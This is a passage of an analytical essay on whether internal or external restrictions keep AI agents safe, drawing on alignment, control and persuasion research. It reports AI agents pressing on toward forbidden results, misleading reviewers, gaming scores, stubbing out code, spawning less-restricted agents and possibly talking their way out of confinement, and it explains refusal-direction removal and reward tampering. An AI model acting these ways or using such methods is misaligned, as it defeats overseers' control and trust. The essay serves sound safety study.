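Chalmers also considered whether developers need to restrict a system's values at all. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral, so if intelligence brings that kind of rationality, more intelligent systems would have better values. David Hume thought that any degree of rationality could go with any goals. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but wasn't certain. Developers can't safely assume Kant was right, and even if he was, a model might become very good at programming and hacking without becoming rational in Kant's sense.

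### Training towards stated rules

In practice, developers mostly pursue the second option, by training models towards preferences or rules that people have chosen. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, survey the main methods. The standard one is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

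1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce answers with higher scores.

The reward model only approximates what people want, so an AI system trained hard against it can give answers that score well for bad reasons. Suppose the reviewers of the electricity company's agent see only a summary of the test results. They will prefer the version in which every test passes, and the reward model will learn to give higher scores to agents that remove failing tests.

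Developers can rely less on hurried reviewers by using constitutional training, in which an AI system compares answers against a written list of principles and its judgements replace many of the human ones. A developer can add a rule such as "never delete a failing test without asking" in a few minutes. But the rule affects the model only through the examples and scores that the AI system produces using it, so finding out what the model has learned from the rule is much harder than writing it.

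Developers check compliance by testing the model's behaviour on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases, and in audits, where another AI plays a user or simulates a workplace over several turns. Li and colleagues think such training improves behaviour on average but doesn't guarantee that a model will obey someone with the authority to stop it. Their benchmark has 900 high-risk tasks for agents, each combining an objective with a restriction, such as an order to stop. An agent running on GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, continued towards the forbidden result in 63% of cases. Two sets of safety add-ons reduced this only to 58% and 59%. The agent often acknowledged the restriction and then looked for another way to reach the same result.

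Li and colleagues generated the tasks with methods designed to get around a model's training and selected them for danger, so 63% isn't an everyday failure rate. They also put the restriction in the text of the task, where the agent could read it and proceed anyway. The result is a good reason for the electricity company to withdraw the permission when it can, rather than rely on a written instruction.

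### Reading and editing the model's internals

Tests of behaviour would matter less if developers could look inside a model and see what it was disposed to do. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for requests that a model refuses and for requests that it answers, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that roughly corresponds to refusing. If v is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is a list of activations, then

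h − (h·v)v

is the same list with the refusal component removed. Adding more of v makes refusal more likely.

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature matches something a person can recognise, such as flattery or a programming error. To check their interpretation of a feature, researchers strengthen or weaken it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

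Looking for deception in a model's internal features doesn't yet work well enough to get around a serious problem with behavioural tests, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognises them. Researchers may label a feature "deception" because it is active in the lies they already know about, and a new kind of lie might not activate it. Training a model until that feature is no longer active is also risky, because the model may end up honest, or it may end up deceiving people in a way the feature doesn't track.

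Developers can also try to remove specific knowledge from a model, which is called machine unlearning. They might remove knowledge about controlling breakers, then test the model by asking it questions. This restricts an ability without changing the model's disposition, so it should help against mistakes and malicious users as well as misalignment. But the electricity company's agent may need the same knowledge for its job, and could regain it from the manuals the company gives it.

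### Keeping written reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If that text reflects how the model reaches its decisions, a person or program can read it and notice a bad plan before the model carries it out. Keeping the text useful restricts how developers design and train the model. They would have to avoid architectures that do most of their reasoning in numbers nobody can read. They would also have to be careful about penalising bad thoughts in the text, since that may teach the model to leave them out while still acting on them. Reading the reasoning is an external safeguard, but its value depends on these choices about the model.

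*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence that reading the reasoning helps. The researchers had AI agents develop training methods, then used a monitor to search the records of 1,601 attempts, including the written reasoning, for signs of cheating. A second check confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would give it a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight cases, agents tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans, and one had written out how it would defend a forbidden training example as a generic one.

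An agent that writes out its plan for an excuse is easy to catch. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found, so it is a minimum, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that was trying hard might write reasoning that looks harmless, so a clean record becomes weaker evidence of good behavior as models get better at controlling what they reveal.

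### Scientist AI

All of these methods are meant to make a goal-directed system behave well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a different kind of system, called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely a statement is to be true but would not act. One part would propose theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers are. Scientists could use it for research, including on how to build more intelligent systems safely, and companies could use it to check the actions that ordinary agents propose. Scientist AI is close to Chalmers's system without goals, but the paper adds a plan for training it.

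The plan addresses both stages at which an ordinary model might acquire goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models acquire human drives, such as self-preservation, by imitating human text. The proposed system, called the Predictor, would first convert most of its sources into records of who claimed what. The sentence "these breakers are safe to close" would become a record that a certain engineer wrote it on a certain date. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like the engineer's, whereas the Predictor would have to explain why the engineer wrote it. For example, the sentence might be true, or the engineer might have been mistaken or have written it to leave work sooner.

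The Predictor's target is the posterior, a standard concept in probability theory. The posterior is the result of taking a prior, which assigns probabilities to statements before seeing any data, and updating it on the whole dataset. Training doesn't reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. The Predictor would therefore have no incentive to flatter users, unlike a chatbot that is rewarded with approval for pleasing answers.

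To use the Predictor as a guard, a company would have it estimate the probability of a given harm with and without a proposed action. The guard converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks any action that raises the log-odds by more than a threshold α. Suppose the electricity company's agent proposes an update, and the Predictor estimates the chance of a blackout at 1% with the update and 0.1% without it. The log-odds are about −4.60 and −6.91, a difference of 2.31, so a guard with α set at 1 would block the update.

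Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Informally, a Predictor behind such a guard could cause a catastrophe only if it underestimated the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible Predictors do this, and training does not reward those that do. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if a disaster required 20 independent errors, each with a one in ten chance, the chance of all 20 occurring together would be 10⁻²⁰.

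That calculation depends on the errors being independent. A single bias, for example towards treating whatever engineers write as true, could produce all 20 errors at once. Separating claims from facts is supposed to remove such biases, but Bengio and colleagues specify only the requirements for this step, not a finished algorithm. The proof also measures harm by what could reasonably be predicted from the Predictor's data. If the dataset contains nothing about a fault in a new type of breaker, an honest Predictor will approve the update that triggers the fault.

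Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that more computing power would make a Scientist AI safer by bringing it closer to the one correct set of probabilities. Present systems, by contrast, seem to them to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. If Bengio and colleagues are right, this internal restriction would grow stronger as the system became more capable.

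Bengio and colleagues admit that a malicious user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. The user would ask it what to do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program can automate the questions. The Predictor would still have no goals of its own, but the combination would pursue the user's goal. Bengio and colleagues therefore also want security measures and laws around the system. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement. In that arrangement, a separate program might propose a software patch, and independent checks and operational controls would supplement the Predictor's forecast.

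Companies may not want a system that only answers questions. According to the 2025 paper, the leading ones are concentrating on agents that can do almost any human task, and the system would have to compete with those agents. If a company uses it only as a guard on an agent, the agent still has whatever disposition its own training gave it.

### Forbidding a kind of agent

Governments could also restrict design by law. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Michael Cohen, who also worked on Scientist AI, discussed the proposal on a podcast of the Center for AI Policy. The host, Jakub Kraus, said the paper defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer plans that it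 expects to do more for a given goal over a long period.

Cohen's argument concerns very capable reinforcement learning agents, which act to maximise reward. People can withhold the reward or switch the agent off. If the agent could take control of the mechanism that delivers the reward, it could set the reward to the maximum, and from then on its main incentive would be to prevent any interruption. The formal version assumes, among other things, that taking control is possible and that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, gathers information when doing so is worthwhile, and can't rule out in advance that tampering with the mechanism would get it more reward.

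The argument is strong for an agent that maximises reward over the long run, but it is less clear that training produces such agents. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so the resulting model may have a collection of habits rather than a goal of maximising reward. Cohen himself said in 2024 that language models were technically reinforcement learners but got most of their strength from imitating human text. He also said that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even magnificent, but argued for a ban because nobody knows how to build those reliably.

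A regulator could not find out by testing either. To learn whether an agent would escape human control if it could, someone has to give it the chance, and it might succeed. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, presents this as the central dilemma. A fake opportunity is safer, but it only works on agents that don't recognise it as fake. Cohen worries that researchers could spend years publishing evidence that fake opportunities work, and that the first agent able to tell the difference would make all of it irrelevant.

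To enforce the ban, Cohen would write the definition into law and add rough indicators of capability, such as a list of dangerous skills and the amount of computation used in training. He wasn't sure where to set the computation limit, and suggested anything from 10 to the twenty-something to 10 to the thirty-something operations. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt whatever their size, because he doesn't expect them to direct their abilities towards superhuman plans.

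This exemption makes the ban more permissive than the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, which limits training runs of every kind. It also makes the ban harder to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but to tell an imitator from a planner, they would have to examine how the developer trained it. Cohen concedes that retraining a large imitator towards a new objective might release abilities it had not been using. If such retraining takes little computation, a developer could legally build the imitator and then convert it in secret.

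Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some harmless systems, but he thinks society can't wait for a more exact boundary. He has also designed an agent that might be acceptable. It works in a sealed room with a human operator and is designed to maximize only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it has no incentive to influence anything outside. If the electricity company used this agent to plan a repair, the agent would receive all its reward before anyone installed the repair, so it would gain nothing from what happened at the breakers afterwards. But it couldn't respond to faults in real time, which is mainly what the company wants it to do. Cohen admits that isolating an agent this way would be inconvenient for some uses.

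### How well alignment training works

Most of the evidence on internal restriction concerns training. The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues is useful because it covers ten failures and tests each remedy on cases that the remedy's designer never saw. The failures include flattering users, stating known falsehoods under pressure, obeying instructions hidden in documents, seeking power, and exploiting a measure of success without doing what the user wants. The electricity company's agent did the last of these when it deleted the test.

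For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. After a monitor checked the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where the other agents could see it. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

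The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the results on the benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would get 40% rather than 57%. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

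The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the researchers, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after a trial and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

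The agents needed about $4 an hour of computing, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. A company that can describe a failure well enough to measure it may soon be able to reduce it cheaply, which would remove one of the main reasons for preferring external restrictions. But measuring the failure well takes work. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise.

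A further experiment was closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model than Opus 4.8, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts. With its best set of about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. The 65% is probably inflated, because Sonnet 5 chose its data by results on that audit. Even after full training, the released version fell well short of a perfect score, although neither score measures how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

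Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive the extensive reinforcement learning that developers use to make models better at other tasks, such as programming. They also chose failures that existing benchmarks could measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* argues that much of alignment research is too vague for anyone to supervise well, so automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then release a misaligned model believing that it had fixed the problem. The two papers are compatible because the second is mainly about failures that people can't measure. These probably include the worst kinds of misalignment, such as a model behaving well until it has an opportunity to seize control.

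Even when tests can measure a failure, training may not remove it in time for a release. Suppose a developer's internal tests showed that a new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Finding this would show the value of checking dispositions before release. But until further training fixed the problem, the developer would have to rely on an external restriction, such as withholding the model from the public.

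### One disposition in every copy

The main advantage of an internal restriction is that it applies wherever the system runs. Suppose the electricity company installs its agent at 500 sites, and each site has a 99% chance of setting the permissions correctly. The chance that all 500 are correct is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, and on average five will be wrong. A good disposition needs no work at the sites. It would also remain if a copy of the agent ended up on an unsecured computer.

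A bad disposition would also be present at all 500 sites. If there is a 1% chance that training left a serious flaw in the agent, the average number of flawed sites is again five, but there is a 99% chance that none are flawed and a 1% chance that all 500 are. Five badly configured substations might cause local blackouts on different days, while a flaw common to all 500 could black out the whole country in an afternoon. A company that trusts its developer's training therefore still has reason to restrict the agent's permissions.

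The company would also struggle to verify that the training worked. If the agent passes 3,000 independent trials without misbehaving, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.1%. At that rate, an agent that performs 10,000 tasks a day could still misbehave ten times a day. The estimate also assumes that the trials resemble the real work and that the agent can't tell it is being tested. The company can't buy a model with a recognised certificate instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most standards for managing AI risk predate the current general-purpose systems, and that there is no stable scientific consensus to build new ones on.

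Later training can undo the restriction. The electricity company might train the agent further on its own fault reports to make it faster, and so teach it again to put closing a report ahead of fixing the fault. Chen and colleagues changed the behaviour of small models in half an hour on one chip, and there is no obvious reason why changing it back should take longer. Someone therefore has to repeat the tests after each update, just as someone has to review the permissions.

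Internal restrictions are weakest against a malicious person who controls the model. Someone who has the weights can rewrite any disposition the developer trained into the model, for example by subtracting the refusal direction or training the model on examples of obeying harmful requests. If the developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through its own servers, an attacker has to persuade or trick the model, which is harder but, as jailbreaks show, possible. The developer then has to guard the servers, since training the model to behave well doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights.

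## The objection that AI systems manage their own work

A company that restricts what an agent may do has to know which agent it is running. The electricity company wrote its list of permissions for one agent that read fault reports and repaired code. Suppose a later version splits a large repair into parts, starts ten other agents to work on them, keeps notes for the next day and writes a new tool to speed up the tests. Nobody has broken a rule, but the company is no longer running the system it wrote the list for.

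The objection is that people write an external restriction for a known system doing a known task, while a self-managing AI system decides its own steps, starts other agents, keeps its own records and changes its own tools. After a while, what is running differs from what people assessed, so the restriction may no longer limit it even though it is still in force. Ordinary useful work is enough to cause this, even if the system isn't misaligned or trying to get around the restriction.

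### Permissions that combine

Suppose the company lets one agent read customer records and another send email, so that neither can leak private records alone. After a storm, the first agent lists the customers who lost power, notes which of them depend on medical equipment at home, and saves the list in a folder that both agents use. The second agent, which tells customers when the power will return, attaches the list to an email to all of them. Thousands of people receive strangers' private medical information, even though both agents stayed within their permissions.

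Giving each agent the least access its task requires doesn't prevent this, because both agents needed the access they had. Someone would have had to consider the two permissions together. Twenty permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a self-managing system can create new combinations whenever it starts another agent. Numerical limits on individual agents have the same weakness. If each agent may restart only one substation controller at a time, 20 agents following that rule could still restart 20 controllers at once.

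Steps that seem harmless can also add up to harm when a single agent works over time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. During limited use inside the company, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed. In one case, each step could look acceptable by itself, but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model while working on the problem.

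### More work than people can examine

Having a person approve the agents' work may not catch such combinations, because agents can produce far more than a person can read. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, had AI agents translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he ran about 50 workflows over 11 days. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

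The result added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour (an invented figure), one person would need about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read them once. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but he mostly supervised the process. He watched the agents' output, changed their instructions when something went wrong, and relied on an existing set of tests that made more than a million checks.

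Within minutes of starting on the full program, agents disrupted one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded changes in shared files. Later, when Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile (turn into something a computer can run), agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He dealt with both problems by rewriting the instructions. Some of the tests could overload the whole machine. For these he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he used the operating system to limit memory and processing power. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

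The new version had 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did, and Sumner reports that all of them are now fixed. It also fixed 128 older bugs. This is good evidence that one person can supervise a large group of agents without reading everything they write. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because Sumner had a working original to compare with and tests that did not depend on the programming language. A company that asks agents for a new program has no original and may have to let the agents write the tests too. The account is also Sumner's own, and his employer makes the agents.

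Evidence from more ordinary work is less encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

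| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout. If careful review per person stays fixed, the share of work that gets it should fall to about 39% × 1.5 / 3.1, or 19%, which is close to the 21% that He and colleagues found. The number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, but reviewers handled most of their extra load by approving changes without comment. The number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period to about 99 out of 310.

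The quality of the software did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against defects or maintenance problems that appear later. It is also weak reassurance about misbehaviour, because developers reverse changes that break something, and a change that quietly gave an agent more access might break nothing. The company encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere.

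Two other papers find a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. For heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. But this group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so agents don't explain the whole gap. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 14% of developers used AI agents to assign other agents to review work. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of changes may have pushed developers towards AI review.

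AI reviewers do find real faults. Sumner's reviewers caught errors that looked plausible and had compiled cleanly. He gave each reviewer only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and told it to assume the code was wrong. But the writers and reviewers were all copies of Claude, so a flaw that training left in every copy could affect both.

### Changes to the software underneath

A restriction on an AI agent usually depends on other software, such as the program that passes the agent's commands to the computer and asks a person before running risky ones. If agents maintain that software, they can weaken the restriction without anyone deciding to change it.

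Bun is an example of how close this already is. Claude Code, the program in which many developers run Claude as an agent, runs on Bun, and Sumner writes that versions since 17 June 2026 have used the translated code. Willison (2026) searched his copy's files and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been officially released, which supports Sumner's claim. So Claude rewrote part of the software that Claude Code's own permission checks run on. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch, and there is no sign that it weakened a check.

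One of the 19 regressions shows how a check could disappear. The original code carried out a necessary step inside a check that ran in every version of the program. The translated line looked almost identical, but Rust, the new language, leaves that kind of check out of the released version, so the step was lost too. The program worked in the debugging version but failed for some users. The damage was minor because the bug only affected a tool that updates web pages while someone edits them. If the missing step had recorded an agent's actions or asked for approval, the loss could have been serious and harder to notice.

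The translation also made the software safer in some respects. Rust prevents many memory errors that attackers can exploit, and in one case it stopped the program where the old version could have written data to the wrong place. If forbidding agents to change any software that the restrictions depend on left the electricity company with old software full of known faults, the company would gain little. It needs someone outside the group of agents to check how each change affects the restrictions.

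### What the replies cost

In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, an essay from around the time of Bostrom's book, the writer Kevin Kelly says he thinks people will reprogram an AI whose decisions they dislike. He calls AI systems reprogramming themselves on their own "the least likely of many scenarios". He argues that engineers have little reason to build a program nobody can alter, and that even a team of them would find it very hard to make one nobody could hack. Kelly also doubts that an AI would gain anything by locking its makers out, though he allows that this "may be possible at some distant time".

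The weakest part of Kelly's argument is his doubt that an agent would gain anything from preventing changes to itself. An agent that pursues a goal does have something to gain, because a changed agent might stop pursuing it. But his main prediction fits what happened at OpenAI, where people disliked what a model did, withdrew it, trained it further and put it back into use. However, Kelly answers a narrower worry than the one the objection raises, because people can lose track of what is running even when no machine is trying to keep them out. The agents that translated Bun were doing what Sumner asked, and the empty placeholders were a bad way of following an instruction.

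Reprogramming a system also requires someone to notice the problem and understand the current software well enough to repair it, and users have to manage without the system in the meantime. OpenAI could pause a research model that few people used. The electricity company could pause its agents only if it still employed engineers who could repair faults by hand, and their salaries would use up part of the money the agents save.

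Another reply is to build a system that can't access its own workings. In *The singularity*, Chalmers describes a version of his simulated world in which the AI systems run separately from the world they live in. If they examined their simulated bodies, they would find no brains, so they would have difficulty changing how they think. People could give them access to their own code later, once they seemed safe.

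The electricity company could do something similar without a virtual world by keeping the permission settings, the program that enforces them and the record of the agents' actions on a computer that the agents can't change. This would mostly solve the problem of agents altering the software behind a restriction. But people would have to maintain that computer, and the agents couldn't repair it if it failed at night. The drawback is much greater for a developer that wants its models to improve themselves or help build their successors, because the design is meant to make that difficult.

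Chalmers also noticed that the AI systems might get around his design by building computers inside their virtual world and creating new AI on them. He expected the simulation's limited speed to hold this back. That limit doesn't apply to an agent that can't alter itself but can start other agents on ordinary servers. Separating a system from its own workings therefore does little to limit the number of agents or the ways their permissions combine.

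Engineers can set permissions for the whole group of agents. An agent started by another agent would receive only permissions that its parent has, and both would count towards the same limits, so a limit of one controller restart at a time would apply to all 20 agents together. To protect the customer records, the company could mark everything that comes from them and block any agent that has read marked material from sending email, even if it got the material from another agent.

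Group rules make the agents less useful because the mark spreads. After the storm, the email agent couldn't read the list of affected customers without losing its ability to write to them. The company could let it fill in only the area and the time power was expected back in a message that staff had written. But then it couldn't help a customer who asked whether the power would return before the battery in her medical device ran out. The rules also cover only agents the company knows are in the group, so they might miss a contractor's agent with access to the shared folder.

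OpenAI applied a similar idea to the steps of a single agent. It built a monitor that follows a whole session, pauses it if the model seems to be getting around a restriction, and asks the user whether to continue. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, so part of the remedy was internal. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, a mild example of what the objection predicts, the model had started another coding agent in a less restricted mode than the task needed.

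OpenAI then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious, and has since been adjusting the monitor to interrupt legitimate work less often. Each interruption also gives a person another decision to make, so a monitor that pauses too many sessions would recreate the overload that He and colleagues found among reviewers.

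### Which restrictions survive

The objection defeats restrictions that name one agent and list what it may do in one task. It also seriously weakens human approval of each piece of work, because the work grows faster than the number of people who can examine it. It has much less force against restrictions on a place or a resource. If the circuit breakers have no network connection, it doesn't matter whether one agent or 64 are running on the company's computers, or which of them wrote the code. Permissions for a whole group fall in between. They can still apply as a system changes, but they block some useful work and require an accurate list of the group's members.

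External restrictions require more effort when AI systems manage their own work, and that effort should be directed differently. But the objection doesn't show that the restrictions are nearly worthless unless the system behaves well, which is one way a critic could refute the weak claim. The electricity company's engineers can't read everything the agents write, but they can read every proposed change to the permission settings, the enforcing software and the physical connections, as long as those changes remain few.

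## The objection that AI systems escape

Reviewing every change to the permission settings protects the electricity company only if its agents can't bypass the existing settings. An agent escapes when it acts outside the environment or permissions its operators meant to confine it to. If capable systems can always escape, external restrictions work only until a system has a reason to do so, and after that safety depends on how the system is disposed to behave.

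### Why a useful system is hard to seal in

The best-known argument against confinement comes from Chalmers, who had earlier proposed confining AI systems himself. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about one of his talks, he first presented simulated worlds as the safest route to advanced AI. Developers would give the systems no way out, feed in nothing from outside, and go slowly. A year later, in *The singularity*, he still recommended simulated worlds but concluded that a truly leakproof one was impossible, or at least pointless.

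People gain nothing from an AI system that has no effect on them. They must at least observe it, so some information always leaves the simulation. The system's creators can also let it out, and they will be tempted to, because many of the benefits they want require giving it access to the real world. A system that knows about them can therefore try to influence them. It could describe the diseases it would cure, or tell them how many people will die in the coming days if it stays inside. Chalmers thought a system far beyond human intelligence could work out which messages would succeed, and might not even need to talk to its observers. If it had read human texts, it could predict their reactions and act within its simulated world in a way that would make them release it.

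A leakproof simulation would therefore also have to keep out information about people. But before anyone decides where to run a model, pre-training has already given it the knowledge Chalmers wanted to withhold. Even a system that had never seen a human text might learn something about its designers from oddities in the world they built for it.

The argument is weaker for less capable systems. A system's messages can get out without the system itself escaping, unless one of them persuades someone who is able to release it. Operators can limit what the system may say. A system that can answer prepared questions only with "safe" or "unsafe" can still mislead people, but it can't promise them cures. Operators can also require several people to agree. If k people must each approve a connection, and the system persuades each one independently with probability p, it gets the connection with probability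 pᵏ. With four people, a system that persuades half of those it talks to succeeds about 6% of the time, but one that persuades 99% of them succeeds 96% of the time, so extra approvers do little to stop a highly persuasive system. They also help less than the formula suggests if the same argument works on everybody, or if three of the four just approve whatever the fourth approved.

Chalmers similarly distinguished superintelligence from weaker systems. He expected at least an initial period in which people could study the weaker systems without giving them control over our world, and he considered this approach almost certainly safer than building AI in physical bodies. Whether that period is already ending depends partly on how persuasive current systems are.

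### Whether AI can talk its way out

In 2010, Chalmers could cite only informal experiments by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one person played a confined AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. Much better evidence on persuasion now exists. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations.

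In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat about a neutral topic. The expert debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

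| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell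 which claims were false.

The electricity company could use this finding by making its agents submit every request for more access on a form with a 50-word limit, and by delivering the form after a delay. The agents might still be as persuasive as a champion debater, but companies have long had to protect themselves from persuasive people.

The conditions in these experiments were very different from those in a control room. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, were talking to strangers and lost nothing by changing their minds, whereas an engineer who reconnects the breakers violates a rule and may lose her job. Hackenburg and colleagues did test behaviour as well as opinion, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p, but these are small sacrifices.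 The researchers had also told the models to persuade people, so the results don't show whether a model would try to do so unprompted.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. This is reassuring about elections but not about escapes, since an engineer has to stay persuaded only long enough to grant access. An agent that talks to 200 employees also needs to persuade only one of them, if that one has the right permission. The study supports Chalmers's premise that text can persuade people, and shows that current models do this better than experts, but it doesn't show that the models could persuade trained staff to let them out.

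### What the undecidability proof rules out

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle because of the limits of computation. Their claim doesn't seem to allow for degrees of ability.

The proof builds on a result that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church reached independently in the 1930s. They showed that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

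Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm. Take any program T and any input I, and build a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two steps:

1. Run T on I, in isolation.
2. Harm people.

HaltHarm(T, I) reaches step 2 only if T finishes, so it harms people exactly when T finishes on I. Anyone with a procedure for deciding whether a given program will harm people could apply it to HaltHarm(T, I) and learn whether T finishes. Turing and Church showed that no procedure can do this for every T and I, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it will harm people.

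The proof is sound, but it concerns a procedure that is right about every possible program, and people can still settle particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of very simple abstract machines with five internal states. In 2016, mathematicians suspected that about 40 of these machines never stop but could not prove it. By 2024, an online collaboration had settled all the five-state machines by working through the hardest ones individually, even though no general method can determine whether machines of every size stop.

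The paper also defines containment very strictly. The guard must stop a program whenever there is reason to predict harm, and must let it act otherwise. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious guard that blocks everything it hasn't shown to be safe within an hour, though such a guard would block a lot of useful work.

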